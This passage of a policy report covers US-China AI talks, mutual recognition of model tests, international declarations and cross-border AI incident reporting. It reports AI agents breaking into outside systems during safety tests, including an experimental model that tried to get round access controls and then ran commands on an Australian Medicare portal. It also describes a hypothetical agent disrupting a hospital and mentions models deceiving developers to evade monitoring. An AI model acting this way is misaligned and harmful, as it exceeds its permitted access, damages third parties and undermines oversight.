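The latest document of this kind, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), comes mainly from China. Its two leaders were Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from foreign bodies such as the British Standards Institution, Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The contributors included no American government agency or AI developer, and everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or the conference. The document is therefore better evidence of China's work with Europe and developing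 countries than of its work with the United States.

The report uses public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI by the end of August 2026. On several measures, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements. The report calls for joint work on evaluation, verification, incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. Most of this would suit the American officials who now talk to China. But the report states that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so it does not commit the Chinese government or anyone else.

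### What the two governments have agreed

Governments started later than researchers. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little else followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

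Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports a US proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

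The two sides describe the arrangement somewhat differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and says both leaders accepted the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's official news agency calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Chinese commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the first round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), whereas the American government presented the November meeting as the first.

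The governments also placed the dialogue inside their trade negotiations. The same senior officials negotiate over tariffs and AI, so a quarrel about trade could easily delay work on safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chip disputes in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But Bessent and He already meet regularly and have the authority to make deals, which a separate committee of scientists might lack.

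Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wants in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them. This sounds more like writing protocols than joint testing, and that would fit the ratings above. If officials only compare how their countries decide what to test and when, neither country has to hand over a model or secret test questions.

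The incident channel commits the governments to less than its name suggests. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that discovered an embarrassing fault in one of its country's models would still have to decide whether to warn its rival.

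Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent then told an American television channel that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

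Bessent described the military agreement in two quite different ways. In one version, humans would take part in every military decision that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a commander could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets. The public can't tell which version, if either, the Chinese government accepts. Even the narrower one covers more than the 2024 agreement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

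Otherwise the summit produced pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that China and the US had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move them from exchanging good practice towards setting requirements, which Trump is unlikely to welcome.

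### What joint papers can measure

Academic cooperation is easier to measure than diplomacy because papers list their authors' institutions. American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and kept that position, although most American safety research had no foreign co-author.

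These figures provide little evidence about sovereign AI. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series stops at about the time ChatGPT appeared and governments began the present wave of national programmes. It shows only that growing technological rivalry didn't prevent joint safety research before then.

The way databases count papers causes further problems. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding up the countries exaggerates the total. Databases also assign authors to countries by the location of their institutions. Suppose a Chinese researcher plans to join a professor in California but can't get a visa, so the two write their paper from different countries. The database records an international paper. If she had moved, it would have recorded an American one.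 A visa rule that made their work harder would therefore appear to increase cooperation.

Joint safety research has quite likely declined more recently, given the falling shares of international papers described earlier and Flynn and colleagues' evidence on hostility. But safety is a small field with some unusually determined advocates of cooperation, so it may not have followed the general trend.

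A better study could compare research areas. Suppose that after a new security rule, joint American and Chinese papers on tests for dangerous abilities fell by 40 per cent, while those on protocols fell by 15 per cent. General hostility should affect both areas, so the difference of 25 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Researchers would need to check that the two areas had followed similar trends before the rule.

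Even this wouldn't isolate the effect of sovereign AI policy, and none of the measurements described here does. Chip controls, research security rules, visa problems, national AI programmes and worsening relations all arrived within a few years. The effect of chip controls would be especially hard to see in counts of papers. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips might still write papers with Americans, but choose smaller models or problems that need less computing power.

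### Has rivalry narrowed cooperation or produced it?

The academic evidence supports fairly well the argument that rivalry has narrowed cooperation. Joint science between the United States and China grew while their governments paid it little attention, and shrank in many fields as security concerns increased. Similar concerns shaped American policy in November 2026. Within days of the United States tightening its chip rules, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rules.

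The argument that separate national AI systems weaken safety cooperation applies less to governments, because Washington and Beijing had hardly any official cooperation on AI to lose. Since 2023 they have established an agreement on nuclear weapons and a regular dialogue, and they plan an incident channel. These efforts mostly cover subjects where a failure would hurt both countries. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

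A shared fear of accidents, rather than rivalry, explains why the United States and China talk at all. The talks in September took place after Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. Two friendly governments would also have wanted to discuss those break-ins, and would probably have agreed to more. Rivalry better explains why the United States and China have only promised warnings and exchanges of practice, while Britain and the United States have tested models together.

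Leaders in the two countries also want different things from the talks. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he accepted that the technology needed watching. Chinese officials want the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador in Washington called joint efforts by the two countries indispensable. A bilateral dialogue suits Washington because it creates no global rules, while Beijing can present it as a step towards them. Both governments can support the meetings without settling this disagreement, but it will matter if anyone proposes binding requirements.

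Other countries have less influence over these talks but a strong interest in them. A scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writing in Global Times (2026), argues that dialogue between the two powers reduces the risk of miscalculation and makes it easier for everyone else to cooperate. He discusses an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, on how members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, are coordinating their AI rules to gain more autonomy. He supports this "third path" but warns that regional rules could become closed systems and add to fragmentation. This is a Chinese view of what smaller countries need, and it serves Chinese interests by giving Chinese companies a role in supplying those countries with technology.

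The talks partly support both sides of the argument about sovereign AI. The United States and China have the most complete AI stacks in the world. Owning them hasn't stopped the two governments from discussing safety, and is probably the main reason each considers the other worth talking to. But countries without such systems may not benefit from the talks. The channel announced in September connects Washington and Beijing, so a warning about a dangerous model wouldn't automatically reach Jakarta or Nairobi, even if hospitals there were using it.

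## Common standards and recognition of each other's tests

A hospital in Jakarta could safely rely on a model that another country had tested, if the Indonesian government had good reason to trust the test. Governments already rely on each other's tests of aircraft and electrical goods. They agree on a technical standard, let approved laboratories test products against it, and accept each other's results or certificates. This is called mutual recognition. No two governments have publicly agreed to mutual recognition for frontier models.

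### From a test method to an accepted certificate

Suppose regulators want to know whether an AI office assistant leaks customers' data. Researchers first develop a test method that specifies the tasks, the number of runs and what counts as a leak. A standards body then turns the method into a standard that other laboratories can follow without asking the researchers. A laboratory tests a particular version of the assistant, usually after a national accreditation body has checked the laboratory's staff and equipment. If the assistant passes, the laboratory or a separate certifier issues a certificate. A foreign regulator that trusts this process can accept the certificate without repeating the test.

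South Korea and Singapore got widely different results when they tested the same assistants for data leaks, because they had built different test environments. A weakness this early in the process undermines every later step, so a useful standard would have to specify the environment as well as the tasks.

A government can also accept a foreign test result but apply its own pass mark. If a laboratory in Singapore tests an AI assistant and finds leaks in 4 of 100 runs, a country that allows 5 would approve the assistant and a country that allows 2 would refuse it, and neither would need to repeat the test. This is easier to negotiate than full recognition of certificates, because the countries don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

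The best-known AI certificate today shows that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023. An auditor checks that the organisation has procedures for handling risk, but doesn't measure what its models can do.

### Who writes the standards

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies vote in it, and experts from companies, universities and governments do much of the drafting. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The standard does not bind a country unless that country writes it into law.

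The committee met in Singapore in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were expected to attend, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) lists the United States, Britain and China among the countries represented. American and Chinese experts were therefore working on AI testing in the same committee before their presidents agreed to a dialogue in May.

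A second project, ISO/IEC 26200, would cover the evaluation of large language models. Its proposed scope excludes proprietary models, which include most of the leading American ones. Voting on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26200* from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By 27 January 2026 the project was at the preliminary stage, which comes before a formal proposal (ISS, *ISO/IEC PWI 26200*). This suggests that the vote didn't produce enough support to begin drafting.

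Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. Companies have a strong reason to follow them, because once the European Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. But the work has been slow. In 2024 the Commission's research service, the JRC, reported that committees were struggling to agree on what new standards should cover. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the most important ones. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expected the first of these standards in 2026, after which it would still have to review them.

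Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. The Commission has delayed work on them to see first how its voluntary code of practice performs, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The delay is defensible, since a standard that takes three years to write could require tests that new models have made useless. But it leaves other governments without a European standard to adopt. The AI Act provides a route to mutual recognition for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, by allowing foreign bodies to assess them if the EU has an agreement with their country. It provides no such route for frontier models, and it doesn't require an outside certificate for general-purpose models.

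The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, votes for the United States at ISO, while NIST, a government agency, develops methods that companies may choose to use. The Network's guidance on automated tests drew heavily on a NIST draft, so a national method can spread among governments without an ISO vote.

China votes at ISO through its national standards administration, which also runs a domestic committee on AI. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), written by a European standards expert posted to China, describes that committee's meeting in December 2025. A speaker named Yang set out the aim of a "closed-loop AI ecosystem", in which Chinese suppliers would provide the chips, models, systems and testing. Yang also said that China's general-purpose models relied largely on foreign sources for high-quality data, so the country is still some way from this aim. Contact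 with foreign standards bodies has continued. In August 2026 CEN-CENELEC (2026) announced that the European AI committee had strengthened its engagement with China at a conference in Shanghai.

### Why a common standard saves so much work

If every pair of countries negotiates its own recognition agreement, n countries need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so ten countries need 45 and thirty need 435. If all thirty instead join a single arrangement based on one standard, each signs one agreement, and a thirty-first country would also sign one instead of thirty.

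Measured by the number of agreements needed, a few blocs with different rules would be almost as efficient as a single system, as long as the blocs accept each other's tests. If the thirty countries formed three blocs of ten, each with its own standard, they would need 30 agreements to join the standards and three between the blocs. That makes 33 in total, compared with 30 for a single system.

Recognition also saves developers time. If an independent evaluation takes 20 business days, 30 countries testing a model one after another would take 600 business days, more than two years. They could all test it at once, but most don't have a team that could do the work.

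The drawback of mutual recognition is that a developer can look for the easiest laboratory. If thirty countries each have one laboratory, and each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). All thirty countries would accept a certificate from that laboratory. Members therefore need the right to inspect each other's laboratories and to suspend those that do poor work.

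Governments that accept each other's tests can also lose a useful second check, like the one that exposed Singapore's scoring fault in the first joint test. They could reasonably accept each other's routine tests and still repeat the tests for the most dangerous abilities.

### Shared technology and different rules

Countries can build on the same chips and models and still regulate them differently, because their politics and legal traditions differ. A company in Dublin and one in Texas may use the same American model to screen job applicants, but only the Irish company has to follow the EU's AI Act. Both countries could still use a common test if each decided for itself what to do with the result.

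Separate stacks can also meet the same standard, because a standard can specify what a product must do without specifying how to build it. Phones with chips from rival manufacturers connect to the same mobile networks because they follow the same radio standards. Similarly, a test for data leaks works whether an AI assistant runs on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

China's aim of supplying its own testing needn't prevent recognition either, because mutual recognition normally relies on each country having its own laboratories. But foreign governments would have reason to refuse Chinese certificates if China didn't let outsiders check how its laboratories worked, and to refuse certificates from American laboratories that kept their methods secret.

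### How aviation regulators accept each other's work

Aviation shows that countries with competing industries can recognise each other's safety checks. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy if the requirements behind it meet the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets that minimum. Each country joins the convention once, as in the arithmetic above.

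Aviation regulators go further in bilateral agreements, which let them rely on each other's reviews of new designs. The United States and the European Union have had one in force since 2011, even though Boeing and Airbus are fierce competitors. When the American regulator certifies a Boeing design, the European regulator reviews selected parts of that work instead of starting again, and the Americans do the same for Airbus.

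This trust failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees, and Europe had relied on the American work. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Europe then carried out its own review, including test flights, and let the aircraft return to service about two months after the Americans did. The agreement between Europe and the United States survived, partly because each side had kept the expertise and the legal power to check for itself.

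This supports national testing capacity, since a regulator that relied entirely on American certificates would have had little to contribute to the review. But it doesn't support strong sovereignty, because China grounded the 737 MAX without having a comparable airliner of its own in service.

Recognizing another country's tests is harder for AI than for aviation. An aircraft certificate applies to a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. An AI developer can change a model, its hidden instructions or its filters overnight, so a certificate might no longer describe the product in use. Governments could require a new test after each major change, but they would first have to agree on what counts as major.

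The evidence behind a certificate is also much weaker for AI. Regulators expect an aircraft system's catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers show this by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the backups that take over when a part fails, rather than by flying a billion hours. They can't yet analyse a language model this way, so evaluators depend on running it many times. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. These figures apply only if real use resembles the test, which is unlikely when users are trying to cause harm.

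Aviation regulators also have more power over manufacturers. Boeing must satisfy the European regulator if it wants European airlines to fly its aircraft. Foreign regulators have much less leverage over an AI developer that releases a model only in its own country.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the autumn of 2026 two groups of governments tried to agree on the early steps of this process. On 21 September, just before world leaders gathered at the United Nations, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure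 every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

These requests cover methods, standards and independent tests, but the signatories didn't promise to accept each other's results. The requests still seem to imply some form of recognition, because many countries could get trusted evaluation only by relying on someone else's laboratory.

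The 22 people who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the number had passed 30 by mid-October. The most important absences at the launch were the United States and China. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Almost all frontier models come from companies in countries that hadn't signed.

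The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call doesn't define the capability thresholds, create an agency or make testing compulsory anywhere. The signatories write of "mandatory" testing, but someone would still have to pass a rule requiring it.

Some campaigners think this approach is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already punish companies under existing laws, including those against hacking. He is largely right about the EU and the United States, but his argument applies less to Kenya or Moldova, which both signed and have little power over a company in California. European officials would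 also need reliable tests to show in court that a model was dangerous, so enforcement and work on standards should help each other.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Macron held a video conference with about 50 participants. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the participants included the leaders of eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The meeting ended with a declaration that companies signed alongside governments.

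The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of those governments but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, and notes that the list is still changing. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers appear on neither list.

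| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| The Call only, at its launch | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the President of the European Commission |
| The Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
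| Neither, on these lists | United States, China, India, South Korea and most other states |

All of the Network's ten members except the United States and South Korea signed at least one of the texts, if the European Commission president's signature counts as the European Union's. Several signatories, including France and the United Arab Emirates, are also paying for national AI systems. At the G7 summit in June, Macron had called for democracies to cooperate on AI and promised more money for French AI companies in case they didn't, as KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports. He evidently sees the two policies as compatible.

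The Paris Declaration promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. Its signatories want the Network to help make results comparable. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. A separate commitment covers warnings about serious incidents.

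A repository would be useful even without mutual recognition. A small country could download a test that someone else had paid for, and researchers could spot results that didn't fit with the rest. But a standard format alone won't make scores comparable, so each entry would also need the details of settings and scoring that the Network asks for in its guidance. The signatories also want evaluators to concentrate on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Findings about weapons and hacking are among the most sensitive, so the public repository will probably contain the least information about some of the signatories' main concerns.

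The commitments by developers are loosely worded. Developers agree to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Anthropic could argue that it met this standard even though it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. The promise to build ways of shutting down models is firmer and covers training and internal use as well as released products.

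Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" would let a government adopt another country's standard, an important step towards mutual recognition. But the commitment has little effect in a country whose authorities have neither established nor recognized any standards.

Even the published texts differ slightly. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's own version, so the omission may come from an earlier draft. However, governments might well disagree about verification.

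Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Declaration is not a treaty and that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to promote international standards when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 could be a more useful forum because the United States, China and India are all members.

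No official EU representative appeared on the Declaration's list of participants, according to *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Yet the European Commission, not the French or Dutch government, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If the Paris group wrote an evaluation framework without the Commission, developers could face two European methods instead of one.

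The countries willing to sign such texts have also changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI governance, while China and India signed it (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). In November 2026, Britain signed, but China and India did not. The US Treasury secretary took part this time, but the United States is not listed as a signatory. So far, these declarations have done little to keep the same countries together long enough to build anything.

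### Regional standards in Southeast Asia

Regional groups can agree more easily than the whole world. In 2002, for example, members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to accept each other's test reports and certificates for electrical and electronic equipment. ASEAN now has eleven members, so a common arrangement for AI could replace 55 separate agreements between pairs of members.

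ASEAN's AI policy is much less developed than this. Its 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics is voluntary. Malaysia promoted a regional network on AI safety while chairing ASEAN in 2025. Singapore does most of the technical work. It hosted the ISO committee's first meeting in the region and was the only ASEAN member to sign the Call at its launch. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the risks cross borders and that more countries needed to join, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

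ASEAN could sensibly start with tests for regional languages and common frauds, which the large AI companies have less reason to study. Malay and Indonesian are similar enough that Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and Singapore could share much of the work. If ASEAN based its tests on ISO/IEC 42119-8, once the committee had agreed on a text, laboratories elsewhere could use the results too. This would also reduce the danger that regional rules become closed systems, which a Chinese scholar raised when discussing ASEAN's plans.

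### One international body or a network of institutions

The Call's signatories left open what kind of international institution they wanted. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea. An agency of this kind could give all its members, including countries that no developer would otherwise deal with, the same information about a dangerous model.

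The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, which are physical materials that a state can't copy. An AI inspector might be able to count chips, but counting them wouldn't reveal what a model had learned to do. The IAEA also depends on states' consent, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and 2009.

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) favours connecting many separate institutions. No single organisation runs the internet. One body develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks, and another body coordinates domain names. He focuses most on security. After the Morris worm, an early self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 these teams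 formed an association to share what they learned, and it still operates.

Komaitis wants AI institutes to work the same way, so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi. They would need common standards, safe ways of sharing sensitive information, accreditation and controlled access to models. He thinks digital sovereignty should mean being able to judge AI for one's own country, without building every component at home. This fits the joint tests, in which people who knew the local language found mistakes that others missed.

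Komaitis's comparison is weakest on access. An emergency team can study a worm on its own computers, but an AI institute can test a closed model only if the developer or its government agrees. He accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and includes access among the things his network would need, but he doesn't explain how institutes would get it from a reluctant company. An international agency would have the same problem unless the United States and China gave it legal powers, and neither seems likely to do so soon.

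The two proposals also overlap, because a network still needs someone to decide which laboratories are good enough. Otherwise, its members would have to go back to negotiating in pairs. A small international body could do this without testing any models itself. It could follow the example of ICAO better than that of the IAEA, because ICAO sets minimum standards and audits how well each state applies them, while national regulators certify the aircraft. Governments that distrust a powerful global agency might accept one that only inspected laboratories. They could begin with tests on open-weight models, because these tests don't require the developer's permission.

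## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Tests before release miss some faults, and governments learn about those only from reports by people who see them happen. Few governments have stable arrangements for sharing these reports, although they should be the easiest safety work to share, because a warning doesn't require a joint laboratory or access to anyone's model.

### From a fault to a warning

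Someone first has to detect the incident. A developer can see what its model did, and the owner of a damaged computer can see what happened to it, but often neither has the other's records. If both are in the same country, a regulator can order them to share those records. This is an advantage of a national system, but each country sees fewer cases.

Suppose a fault appears once in ten million uses, and analysts recognise it as a pattern only after seeing it twice. A single system with 50 million uses a month produces five cases a month on average, so the chance of at least two in a month is about 96 per cent. If ten national systems divide the same use equally and their operators don't exchange reports, each produces half a case on average. The chance that analysts in a particular country see at least two is then about 9 per cent, and the chance that analysts in any of the ten do is about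 61 per cent. This assumes that all ten systems have the same fault, as they might if they were built on the same open model.

Next, someone classifies the event and decides whether it is serious enough to report. Countries that use the same American models define incidents differently, and countries with separate systems may do so too.

The developer or the victim then notifies a regulator. A domestic developer usually knows which regulator to call, and that regulator can punish it for not reporting. A foreign developer may have no duty to report and may not know whom to contact.

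Notifying other states is the least developed step in incident reporting. Inside the European Union, national authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the European Commission. California's law lets officials share reports with the federal government but does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. The planned US-China channel and the Paris Declaration's commitment on warnings are meant to fill part of this gap. A closed national system would make the gap harder to fill, because a useful warning might reveal how a secret model works.

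Finally, governments and companies respond by repairing the weakness, stopping the model, or both. A government can take its own website offline regardless of who made the agent that attacked it. It can order a domestic developer to stop the agent, but it has to ask a foreign developer to do so.

### What the main schemes require

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025 so that countries can combine their records. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report can contain, seven of which every report must include. It distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have caused it. Governments can choose whether to adopt the framework, and it doesn't oblige anyone to report.

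The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of those general-purpose models can meet their duties. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Scheme | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
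| OECD framework | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment; hazards are a separate category | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
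| EU code of practice | The same harms, with a separate time limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that signed it, to the European AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
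| New York | Largely the same as California | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Each of these time limits starts when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred, not when the incident happens. A company that looks carefully for incidents therefore has to report them sooner than one that barely looks.

#### One break-in under five sets of rules

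Suppose a Californian company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent breaks into computers at a hospital in Lyon, copies staff passwords and disables the appointment system for six hours. The staff switch to paper, and nobody gets hurt.

Under the OECD's definitions this is an incident, because the agent disrupted infrastructure. If the agent had copied nothing and left the appointments alone, the event would probably be a hazard. The EU's rules for high-risk systems wouldn't apply, since a general research agent isn't in a high-risk category, and a six-hour outage isn't irreversible anyway. The code of practice seems to require a report within five days because of the security breach. But the company could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it has never offered in Europe.

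California would probably not require a report. Its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company would have to report only if the agent had also deceived it to get around its monitoring, and the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The result would be much the same in New York.

If the outage delayed an ambulance and a patient died, the company would have to report a loss of control to California within 15 days and, once the RAISE Act applies, to New York within 72 hours. The agent has the same fault whether or not someone dies, which is a matter of luck. If laws require reports only after a death, regulators will miss most of the warnings that could prevent one. Even after the death, neither state law would require the company to tell France.

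### The breach of the Medicare portal

The best-documented case of late reporting across borders involves two allies, the United States and Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

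The model first tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The model found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

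Nobody seems to have noticed the earlier incident at the time. OpenAI began searching its old records only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's search covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the search also found activity at three other Australian bodies. In Victoria, for example, agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, though OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been open to them. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. The formal notice came about a week later, according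 to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of documents released to parliament. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the security team found it on Friday afternoon. The next Tuesday, the team confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening.

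| Stage | Dates in Australia, 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
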